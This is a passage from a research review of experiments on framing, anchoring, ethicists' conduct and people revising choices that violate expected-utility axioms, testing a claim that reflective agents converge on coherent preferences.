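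Participants who were told to reflect judged Push and Drop more harshly, and 39% of them rated their two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. Reflecting seems to have changed which considerations people gave weight to, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller.

Philosophers who reported familiarity with the issues, stable opinions on them or expertise didn't show significantly smaller effects than other philosophers either. For the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 77% said they were already familiar with them, 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. The share of ethics professors who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the remaining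 philosophers. The difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the groups were small (13% of 497 is about 65 people), so the study could have missed a modest benefit from expertise.

These results are hard to attribute to poor reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the bat-and-ball test that correlates with consistency in the budget experiments. They also cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone than college students to framing effects in the disease problem.

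The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the framing effect may not be a mistake. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". On that reading, programme A is better in the first version than in the second. But the difference between the wordings was smaller in each person's second disaster problem, even though it used the same phrases as other people's first. Mandel's explanation doesn't predict this. Experts on framing should also know that the numbers are meant to be exact. A simpler explanation for the smaller difference is that some people noticed the two problems were similar and stuck to their first answer. Their answers would then be consistent, but which programme they favoured would still depend on the wording they saw first.

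The 2015 study did not reproduce an important 2012 result, that the order of cases affected whether philosophers accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect. In 2015, 59% accepted it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second. However, the new questionnaire left out the other kinds of moral case and put the disaster problems before the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers took it under conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. A related effect did appear, with 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop thinking it better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their judgments of cases.

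### Economists and a conference fee

Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2007), in *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, tested framing with real money instead of hypothetical disasters, on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The participants were 120 researchers, mostly experimental economists, who had submitted papers to a 2006 conference in Nottingham. They all had to pay $50 more if they registered after 10 July. Half received an email that described the difference as a discount for registering early, and the other half received an email that described it as a penalty for registering late.

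| Participants | Early registration, "discount" | Early registration, "penalty" |
|---|---|---|
| Junior (PhD students) | 67% of 18 | 93% of 27 |
| Senior | 88% of 43 | 81% of 32 |

The word "penalty" apparently made junior researchers more likely to register on time. It made senior researchers slightly less likely to, but that difference could easily be chance. Gächter and colleagues conclude that juniors are prone to framing effects but seniors are not, and suggest that this fits other evidence that experience reduces anomalies, such as List's findings about sports-card dealers.

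The experiment is realistic, but the result for juniors depends on very few people. If one more of the 18 juniors in the discount group had registered early, the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level. The seniors' apparent immunity could come from knowing about framing effects, from having registered for many conferences or from not caring much about the money. Established academics may have research budgets that pay their fees or assistants who handle their registration, and $50 means less to a professor than to a student.

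### Judges, estate agents and irrelevant numbers

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether irrelevant numbers affect legal professionals, despite judges' long training, written rules and strong reasons to be fair. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told the number was random. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

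In another experiment, junior lawyers rather than experienced judges produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Afterwards, 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it still affected the sentences they gave.

Other anchors also influenced judges' sentences. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. In the studies that Englich reviews, experienced judges were as susceptible to anchoring as junior lawyers, but felt more certain of their decisions. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found similar problems when over 600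 trial judges in three countries decided hypothetical cases. Judges also gave shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years.

Anchors may work partly by changing which arguments come to mind. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that incriminating arguments came to mind more easily for participants after a high demand than after a low one. A judge who sincerely ignores the number may therefore still weigh arguments that it brought to mind. This would help explain why warning people about anchoring did not reduce it in the laboratory studies that Englich cites.

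Listing prices also influence estate agents' appraisals. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had agents and students tour and appraise a house, and both groups gave higher values when the listing price was higher. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for professional agents. The index is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors, so a listing price $30,000 higher would raise agents' estimates by about $20,000.

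Unlike a throw of the dice, however, a listing price can be informative, because sellers often know something about their own houses. An agent who gives it some weight may be reasoning well, since only the experimenter knows that this particular price is uninformative. The effect also seems much smaller in actual sales. Across more than 14,000 transactions, overpricing a home by 10–20% raised the final price of the average home by only $117–$163. The sentencing experiments are therefore better evidence of incoherence among professionals than the property experiments.

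### The expertise defence

Some philosophers respond to evidence about biased judgments with the expertise defence. They argue that ordinary people's erratic reactions to trolley cases shouldn't discredit philosophers' judgments, just as ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity don't lead anyone to distrust mathematicians. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results seem to refute this, but Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that their 2012 study was a poor test.

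Rini argues that the cases should have been too familiar for their order to matter. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should simply repeat an established opinion, even if some bias originally shaped it. The order effect therefore needs an explanation, and Rini offers several that would leave the defence intact. Some respondents may not have been real experts, some may have rushed, and some may never have made up their minds. Others may have known that their opinion wavered and so wouldn't have relied on it in their work. Philosophers aim to build theories on considered judgments, which are confident and stable, and the experiment may have affected only less considered ones. A study by Jennifer Wright provides some evidence that people can tell which of their judgments are stable, since non-philosophers' more confident judgments were less sensitive to order.

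Rini also points out that only a minority of philosophers shifted, about 42% on the Doctrine of the Double Effect and 34% of ethics specialists. These figures are minimums, though, because they come from comparing two groups, where shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

In the 2015 study, philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less susceptible than the rest, which answers part of this objection. But they reported this at the end of the questionnaire and may have been mistaken. A 15-second delay is also very different from months of work on a paper, with colleagues and referees raising objections. The defence may therefore hold for the arguments that philosophers publish. It gives less support to the convergence claim, which is about how an agent chooses in general, including in cases it has not studied for years.

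Horvath and Wiegmann got more positive results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a large online experiment that tested five effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The average effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. The disease problem produced the largest effect overall and clearly affected both groups. Philosophers did better on a case in which someone can save five swimmers by diverting a shark towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more strongly with diverting the shark when the statement mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant difference.

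Under a looser statistical standard, two more effects appeared in both groups, including the decoy effect, in which adding an unattractive option changes how people judge the original ones. The fifth effect, a difference between judging one's own actions and other people's, appeared in neither group, although Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had found it in both. So at least one reported bias among philosophers may not be real. The philosophers' advantage in the shark case is also uncertain. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that it would lose statistical significance after a correction for testing several effects at once.

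### The type of problem and the quality of feedback

If philosophers do have an advantage in the shark case, it may be because participants read in the story itself that five people will live and one will die. The statement they rate draws attention to only one of these facts, but a careful reader can still consider the other. In the disease problem, people have to work out the second description for themselves, and nothing prompts them to do so. This would match Stanovich and West's finding that intelligence helps more when the problem contains everything needed to see the error. But the pattern is tentative, and Horvath and Wiegmann doubt that anyone could predict without experiments which effects experts will resist.

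A lack of feedback may also explain why experts remain susceptible. Rini reports an argument by Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues (2010) that philosophical training is unlikely to provide the kind of feedback that builds this sort of expertise in other fields. A chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose, but nothing comparable happens to a philosopher who misjudges Push. Judges also rarely learn that a sentence was too long, which may be why experience made them more confident but no less susceptible. By contrast, people who saw the results of repeated gambles in Van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment became more consistent.

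Estate agents and traders complicate this explanation, because both get plenty of feedback. But an agent who sees what a house sold for never sees what it would have sold for with a different listing price. The Chicago traders saw their profits and losses every day, yet how often they saw results still affected them more than it affected students. Feedback probably has to reveal a particular inconsistency to correct it, and ordinary professional experience seldom provides such feedback. None of these experiments varied the quality of feedback while keeping the profession and the task the same, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

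Changing the procedure may work better than relying on the expert's judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback. Englich found that even defence lawyers move their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand without realizing it. She suggests that defendants might do better if the defence could make its final case before the prosecution.

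## Do ethicists and decision theorists live by the theories they study?

Ethics professors in the United States hold somewhat stricter moral views than other professors, but they behave much the same. Studying ethics can still change behaviour a little, since students buy less meat after a class on whether eating it is wrong. There is hardly any evidence on how decision theorists make their own decisions, and most of it is anecdotal.

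The convergence claim is partly about conduct. Omohundro's agent clarifies its goals and then changes itself to serve them better. Ethicists do something like clarifying goals for a living, so one might expect them to do more than other people to bring their conduct into line with those goals. But people can act against their principles and still have coherent preferences. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong can eat it every day and satisfy all four axioms, provided they consistently want the meat more than they want to avoid doing wrong. The evidence on ethicists therefore bears directly on whether reflection changes what people do, and only indirectly on whether it makes their preferences coherent.

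### What ethicists believe and what they do

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about eight moral issues. The professors rated actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and then reported their own behaviour. On some issues, the researchers also checked what the professors did, using voting records, a membership list and replies to emails they had written to look like messages from students.

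The figures below come from an earlier manuscript of the study, Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). "Meat" means mammal meat. The charity averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large answers, and they exclude people who answered zero.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
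| Ate meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Share of income a typical professor should give to charity | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of income they reported giving in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Rated regular voting as good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Votes per year in state records (everyone contacted) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad. Yet 27% of the ethicists who called it bad had eaten it at their last evening meal. The contrast was sharper among female philosophers born in 1960 or later. Of these, 22 of 27 called eating meat bad, but 38% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 37% of everyone else.

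One meal per person is a noisy measure, however. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) give a 95% confidence interval that runs from ethicists eating meat 18.5 percentage points less often than professors outside philosophy to 2.2 points more often, so the survey could have missed a real difference. Ethicists were also more likely to say they ate no meat (27%, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of other professors), though respondents seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Among those who claimed to eat meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, but the figure should have been at most 14% if their reports were accurate.

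The charity results are harder to interpret because other philosophers reported giving the least but were the only group that responded to a charitable incentive. The researchers had promised half the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. This raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%, while the rate among ethicists was 59% with or without the promise.

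The email test shows how far self-reports can differ from behaviour. About half of each group claimed to answer every student email. Of the 122 who claimed this, had a confirmed address and received all three test emails, only 31% answered all three. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognized.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also pooled 17 measures from this survey and their other studies, from slamming doors during conference talks to library books that went missing. They counted a breach of the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations of ethicists and 21.1% of observations of other philosophers. The confidence interval for the difference is narrow, from 1.5 points fewer breaches among ethicists to 0.8 points more, and giving every measure equal weight barely changes the result. Ethicists could still behave better in ways that are hard to count, such as how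 gently they speak to their children.

*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019), a survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, also found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, with ethicists reporting both stricter views and better behaviour. On some other issues, ethicists and other philosophers held more lenient views, so the stricter views of American ethicists may not be a general effect of studying ethics.

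### What happens when students take an ethics class

These surveys can't separate the effects of studying ethics from differences between the people who choose to study it. If people who worry about their own failings are drawn to ethics, reflection might have improved their behavior to the average. An experiment with students avoids most of this problem. Earlier evidence was sparse. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two data sets on donations, which suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect.

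Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a video. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who had taught the ethics of eating meat, expected the first group to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophers' views on meat had seemed to make so little difference to what they ate.

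Cokelet and Singer were right. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The groups differed more in their opinions than in their purchases, with 43% of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

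Other results were less encouraging. Only 10% of the students in either group who used a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant bought a meal without meat or fish. The charity article may even have backfired, since students who had discussed it were less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or realized how many ordinary pleasures, such as restaurant meals, the article counted as luxuries.

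All the teaching assistants in the meat group were vegetarians, so students might have responded to their example rather than to the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the experiment with both vegetarian and non-vegetarian teachers, and showed only half the students a film of factory farms. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% among students who took the classes and stayed constant among those who did not. Opinions shifted about equally with and without the film, and also shifted among students whose teachers said they were not vegetarians. The purchase data cover only 113 of the students who took the classes, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

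It is also unclear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to track purchases for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it. In a study they describe, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) taught economics students about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

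Meat is also the issue on which ethicists' own conduct looks most different from other people's. Arguments about meat may be unusually easy to act on, because the choice comes up several times a day and the implications are obvious. The effect is still small, considering that most philosophers who write about the subject agree on it, according to Schwitzgebel and colleagues.

### How decision theorists make their own decisions

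There seems to be no comparable survey of decision theorists. The mathematician and statistician Persi Diaconis tells a much-repeated anecdote in *The Problem of Thinking Too Much* (2003). He was deciding whether to move from Stanford to Harvard, and had talked about it until his friends were bored. One of them pointed out that he was a leading decision theorist and suggested that he list the costs and benefits and roughly calculate his expected utility. Diaconis replied, "Come on, Sandy, this is serious."

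The story, often told as a joke about decision theory, suggests that Diaconis didn't think of using the theory for a decision that mattered to him, even though he was an expert in it. It doesn't show that he chose incoherently, since people can be coherent without calculating anything. Diaconis also collected rules of thumb that his friends used, such as finishing whichever job is nearest to done, and found them more useful than theoretical conclusions about how much to think.

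Evidence about managers is broader but less direct, since most managers are not decision theorists. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, write that explicit decision theory is largely absent from business, apart from the research departments of financial institutions and some capital-intensive industries. They think virtually all executives would accept the basic axioms in principle. If they are right, many people accept the theory as an ideal but rarely use it.

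### Why the theories change so little

Weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgment, could explain why an ethicist who condemns eating meat then orders a steak. It less easily explains why about a fifth of the ethicists who thought it bad not to have an organ donor symbol on one's driving licence had no symbol on their own, since getting one hardly requires sustained self-control. Where weakness of will is the cause, people fail to do what they want to do on reflection. That counts against the idea that humans actually converge, but not against the idea that they have a motive to. A machine with the same motive might converge if it could change itself more easily than people can.

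Another possibility is that people aim to be about as good as their peers, rather than as good as their principles require. Ethicists who become convinced that morality demands more would then conclude that everyone falls short, and carry on as before. This would explain why they behave so much like other professors. There are also signs of peer influence in the classroom. In the second meat experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues invited students to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 1 of 19 in one discussion group to 11 of 14 in another. One teacher reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. But students in the first experiment bought less meat for at least several weeks on a campus where most people had not taken the class, so matching one's peers can't be the whole explanation.

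This explanation doesn't count against convergence on coherence. Someone can consistently prefer to be as decent as their colleagues and no more, as long as the description of each outcome includes what the colleagues do. Studying ethics teaches such a person what morality requires, but gives them no new reason to want to do it.

People might also use theory to justify what they were going to do anyway. If ethicists did this when they reflected, their views would match their behaviour more closely than other people's do. The voting data fit this well. All three groups voted equally often, but Schwitzgebel and Rust found that the correlation between how highly people rated voting and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. The pattern was reversed for charity, where the correlations between how much people thought a typical professor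 should give and how much they gave were 0.33, 0.46 and 0.62, in the same order. Across all the issues, the correlations were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.16, and the differences could easily be chance. Justification after the fact may therefore explain some of ethicists' views, but it isn't a general pattern.

When people adjust their principles to fit their habits, they become more consistent without getting better at pursuing the values they started with. This counts against the mechanism behind the convergence claim, in which values stay fixed and conduct changes to serve them. Something similar may have happened in the 2012 trolley study, where the order of the cases seems to have influenced which principle philosophers accepted. Decision theory can also be used to justify conduct in business. Gilboa and colleagues recommend it partly because a manager whose investment loses money will find an explicit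 model easier to defend than a gut feeling.

The remaining explanation is that the theory is unsuited to large, vague decisions. This fits Diaconis's choice well, but it can't explain what ethicists eat. Gilboa and colleagues contrast problems that software can solve with problems that people can barely state. For example, an algorithm can assign 12 salespeople to 12 territories at the lowest travel cost, using a table of 144 costs to find the best of about 479 million possible assignments. But a company considering a strategic acquisition may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. A career choice raises a further difficulty, because it requires combining income, satisfaction, working conditions and prestige into a single number. In an abstract quoted in the reading notes *Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore argues that a general account of rational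 decisions under uncertainty has to look beyond Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility with personal probabilities that a person updates on evidence.

How much this counts against convergence depends on what makes the decisions hard. Sometimes the problem is only the amount of calculation. Diaconis gives the example of dividing objects between two suitcases as evenly as possible. No known method always finds the best division quickly. But with a simple rule, placing the objects from heaviest to lightest and always in the lighter suitcase, the heavier suitcase never ends up weighing more than 7/6 of what it would under the best division. Using a rule like this is compatible with Yudkowsky's version of the claim, which allows for limited computation, and a more capable agent could calculate more.

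The problem is more serious if the person has no definite preference to calculate from. Diaconis may have neither preferred one university nor been exactly indifferent between them, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. That would violate completeness, and more computing power would not obviously supply the missing preference. But Diaconis later decided that he should have made the list after all, if only to find out what he really wanted. He compares it to tossing a coin and noticing, while it is in the air, which side you are hoping for. On that view he did have a preference, and a rough calculation might have helped him find it.

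## Do people correct their violations when they reflect on them?

People who discover that their preferences are circular usually revise them. They less often correct violations of independence, and it is hard to tell how many people keep those violations on principle and how many don't see that their choices conflict with the axiom.

### How Savage changed his mind

Allais put his two problems to Savage over lunch at the Paris conference on risk in May 1952. Savage chose 1A and 2B, the Allais pattern. Two years later, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, he wrote that he had since changed his second answer and so "corrected an error".

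In Savage's version, the prizes are $500,000 and $2.5 million. He pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 tickets and set aside tickets 12 to 100, where his choice doesn't affect the prize. On tickets 1 to 11, both problems offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure $500,000, which supported his original choice of 1A but also supported 2A, the option he had originally rejected.

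Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct the change in four steps:

1. Savage reads the gambles as lists of probabilities and immediately prefers 1A and 2B.
2. He looks at the tickets. Assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he prefers 2A to 2B. Assuming that any other ticket comes up, he is indifferent.
3. He reasons that, since one of tickets 1 to 11 may come up, he prefers 2A overall.
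4. He now has two opposite preferences, and the older one fades.

The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason from "rationality requires this" to complying. Savage avoids the difficulty because his premises are about tickets and money, not about whether he ought to obey the axiom. But only the third step is reasoning. In the fourth, he simply finds that a preference has gone. Similarly, Savage described looking at three circular preferences side by side and noticing that at least one was no longer a preference. In the Allais case the change was less complete, since he still felt an "intuitive attraction" to his original answers.

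It is less clear why 2B was the error. Savage gives the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any more. He then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage doesn't explain why the second comparison is the correct one. Similarly, one percentage point seems trivial when the chance of winning nothing rises from 89% to 90%, but important when it rises from zero to 1%. The lists of probabilities draw attention to the first comparison and the tickets to the second, so Savage may have exchanged one framing effect for another. In his favour, he still approved of the new answer even when he felt drawn to the old one.

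### A general test

In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test of rationality that generalizes Savage's experience. As Dietrich and colleagues present it, behaviour is rational for a person if they don't want to change it after seeing the theory's analysis of it. If they do want to change it, it was irrational by their own standards, and theorists may reasonably "preach" the theory to them. The same violation can therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another.

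The convergence claim implies that most people who violate the axioms will want to change their choices once the violations are explained to them. However, someone who misunderstands the explanation may see no reason to change, and Gilboa's test would still count that person as rational. Revision experiments show people their own violations and let them change their choices, but it has been hard to tell from the results whether those who kept their choices misunderstood the explanation or disagreed with the axiom after considering it.

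Kenneth MacCrimmon ran a pioneering study in 1968. He gave people problems that tend to produce violations of several axioms, discussed their answers with them and let them revise. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. But the samples were small, the incentives were weak or absent, and people may have changed their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an expert.

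In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais-type problems with imaginary prizes, then showed them arguments against their answers. The most common pattern of answers still violated independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, note that few people changed their answers, which suggests the pressure to agree with an experimenter may not be very strong. With so few people and no real money at stake, though, the study is weak evidence.

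### Breaking independence into small steps

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to make the axioms simple enough to need no explanation. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choices in seven formats. For example, one format showed a gamble in two stages, while another showed only the final outcomes and their probabilities. An expected utility maximizer would choose the same way in both. By comparing neighbouring formats, they split the independence axiom into six small requirements, each of which says that a person should choose the same way in two formats.

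When a student's answers conflicted, the computer displayed both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. Students with circular preferences could rank the options or decline to. The table shows the results for 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later.

| | First answers | End of second session |
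|---|---|---|
| Inconsistencies between formats, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Circular preferences, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Students with no inconsistencies between formats | 4.0% | 33.8% |

When students explained why they had made their answers consistent, they said in 45.7% of cases they had made a mistake at first. In another 38.4%, they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted, which sounds more like forming a preference than correcting one.

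Some of the improvement also wore off between sessions. The median number of inconsistencies fell from six to two in the first session, had risen partway back by the start of the second, and fell to one by the end. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, the final choices in the two sessions matched 77.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the first answers. Most students therefore removed many of their contradictions within each session but did not settle on one lasting set of preferences.

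Reflection did not reduce violations of one of the six requirements, which says that people's investment plans for age 50 should be the same whether or not they also had to decide about a safe investment at 35. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at first and 14.2% at the end. They may have been comparing their later options with the safe sum they had passed up. Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation, but it didn't fit the data, because the violations made students more cautious about as often as they made them bolder.

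The study is good evidence that people accept most of the small steps that lead to the independence axiom. It is weaker evidence about the Allais problem, because the students saw only gambles with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 100%, and never had to weigh a sure fortune against a 1% risk of nothing.

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck used real money and asked people whether they accepted the axioms before testing whether they followed them. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a rule about unspecified gambles, drawn as coloured circles. For each rule, they could let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. They then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which had produced violations in earlier studies. The computer then showed them each conflict between their choices and the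 rules they had selected, and they could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

In the abstract, 83% of participants selected independence as a rule, but 75% of those participants then violated it at least once, producing 96 violations in all. Most often, in 47% of the 96 cases, they left the conflict as it was. When they did resolve it, they usually sided with the axiom, as Savage had. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 34% of the 96 cases and dropped the rule in 16%.

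Fatigue probably explains some of the inaction. Across all the rules, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting the rule choose, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

An online follow-up with 500 people compared responses to the independence axiom with scores on an extended Cognitive Reflection Test. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. This fits poorly with the convergence claim, which implies that better reasoners should be more willing to side with the axiom. People who changed their choices also made their first click after 28 seconds, compared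 with 41 seconds for people who dropped the axiom. The faster group may have had a stronger preference for the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or they may have deferred to it without much thought.

### Hearing the case for the other side

In 2024, two researchers at the University of Osnabrück published a larger version of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, with 147 participants and real money. The gambles appeared as strips of 100 numbered tickets, so people could see which part the two options shared. After choosing, participants who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, while those who had followed it read an argument for the Allais pattern. Everyone then chose again.

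| First choices | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle (87 people) | For the Allais pattern | 54 | 33 |
| Violated the principle (60 people) | For the principle | 32 | 28 |

The two groups of converts almost cancelled out, so the share of people violating the principle stayed at about 41%, but the kind of violation changed. At first, the Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. Savage's argument had persuaded 16 people to give up the reverse pattern, and Allais's had persuaded 31 to adopt the Allais pattern.

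The researchers conclude that violating the principle can be reasonable. The design somewhat favours that result, because some participants read an argument for the Allais pattern but nobody read one for its reverse. The 31 converts also hadn't read Savage's argument, so they may not have understood what they were rejecting. Only 17 people, or 12% of the sample, showed the Allais pattern both before and after reading the case for the principle. They are the experiment's best candidates for people who endorse their violations on reflection. A larger group, 54 people, read Allais's argument and were unmoved by it.

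### Two new looks at the evidence

Bayle and colleagues re-examined Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. The original experiment had also offered participants the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants selected these absurd rules only 11% of the time, but when they did, they could also revise their choices to fit them. If they were as willing to revise their choices for an absurd rule as for a sensible one, their corrections may reflect a general habit of following rules.

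Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from just A and B. Consistency requires people to make the same choice each time they face it. Branch independence requires a choice between two gambles to stay the same when a part they share is replaced with a different shared part. The Allais pattern violates this rule as well as independence.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
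|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |

After adjusting for some people contributing many violations, Bayle and colleagues found that people clearly corrected violations of the axiom more often than violations of its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For consistency and branch independence, there were too few violations of the opposite rule for a fair test. The result for independence is more reliable, because the online follow-up recorded 471 violations of the axiom and 216 of its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule they had broken in 31% of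 cases for both.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The effect was in the same direction as in the original study but much smaller. However, 51% of participants had selected the absurd rule, so many of them may have been paying little attention.

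Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the axioms look too attractive. In their own version, with 237 participants in Bonn, they left out the absurd rules and called the sensible ones "choice assistants". Participants reviewed all their choices relevant to an axiom together, whether or not they had selected or violated it. The display also made it easier to see why someone might want to violate an axiom, as in this pair of gambles:

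| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Gamble 1 dominates gamble 2, since both have a 20% chance of €30 but gamble 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and gamble 2 only 38%. Yet someone who takes gamble 1 and draws the number 90 gets nothing and knows that gamble 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might take gamble 2 even knowing that it is dominated.

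The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up selecting it, and intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up not selecting it. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. The final column below includes only people who had selected the axiom at the start, which is closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach.

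| Axiom | Selected it at the start | Intentional share of clear violations | Intentional share among people who selected it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Some of the violations counted as intentional may not have been deliberate. Participants kept their original decision about an axiom 90% of the time. Someone who initially preferred to make their own choices, violated the axiom and then changed nothing would count as violating it intentionally, even if they had given it little thought. Declining to let a rule choose also doesn't amount to rejecting it, because a person who expects to follow the rule anyway has little reason to hand over the decision. However, Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom, which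 excluded anyone who had objected to it from the start. The true share of deliberate violations probably lies between the last two columns.

### Why the experiments disagree

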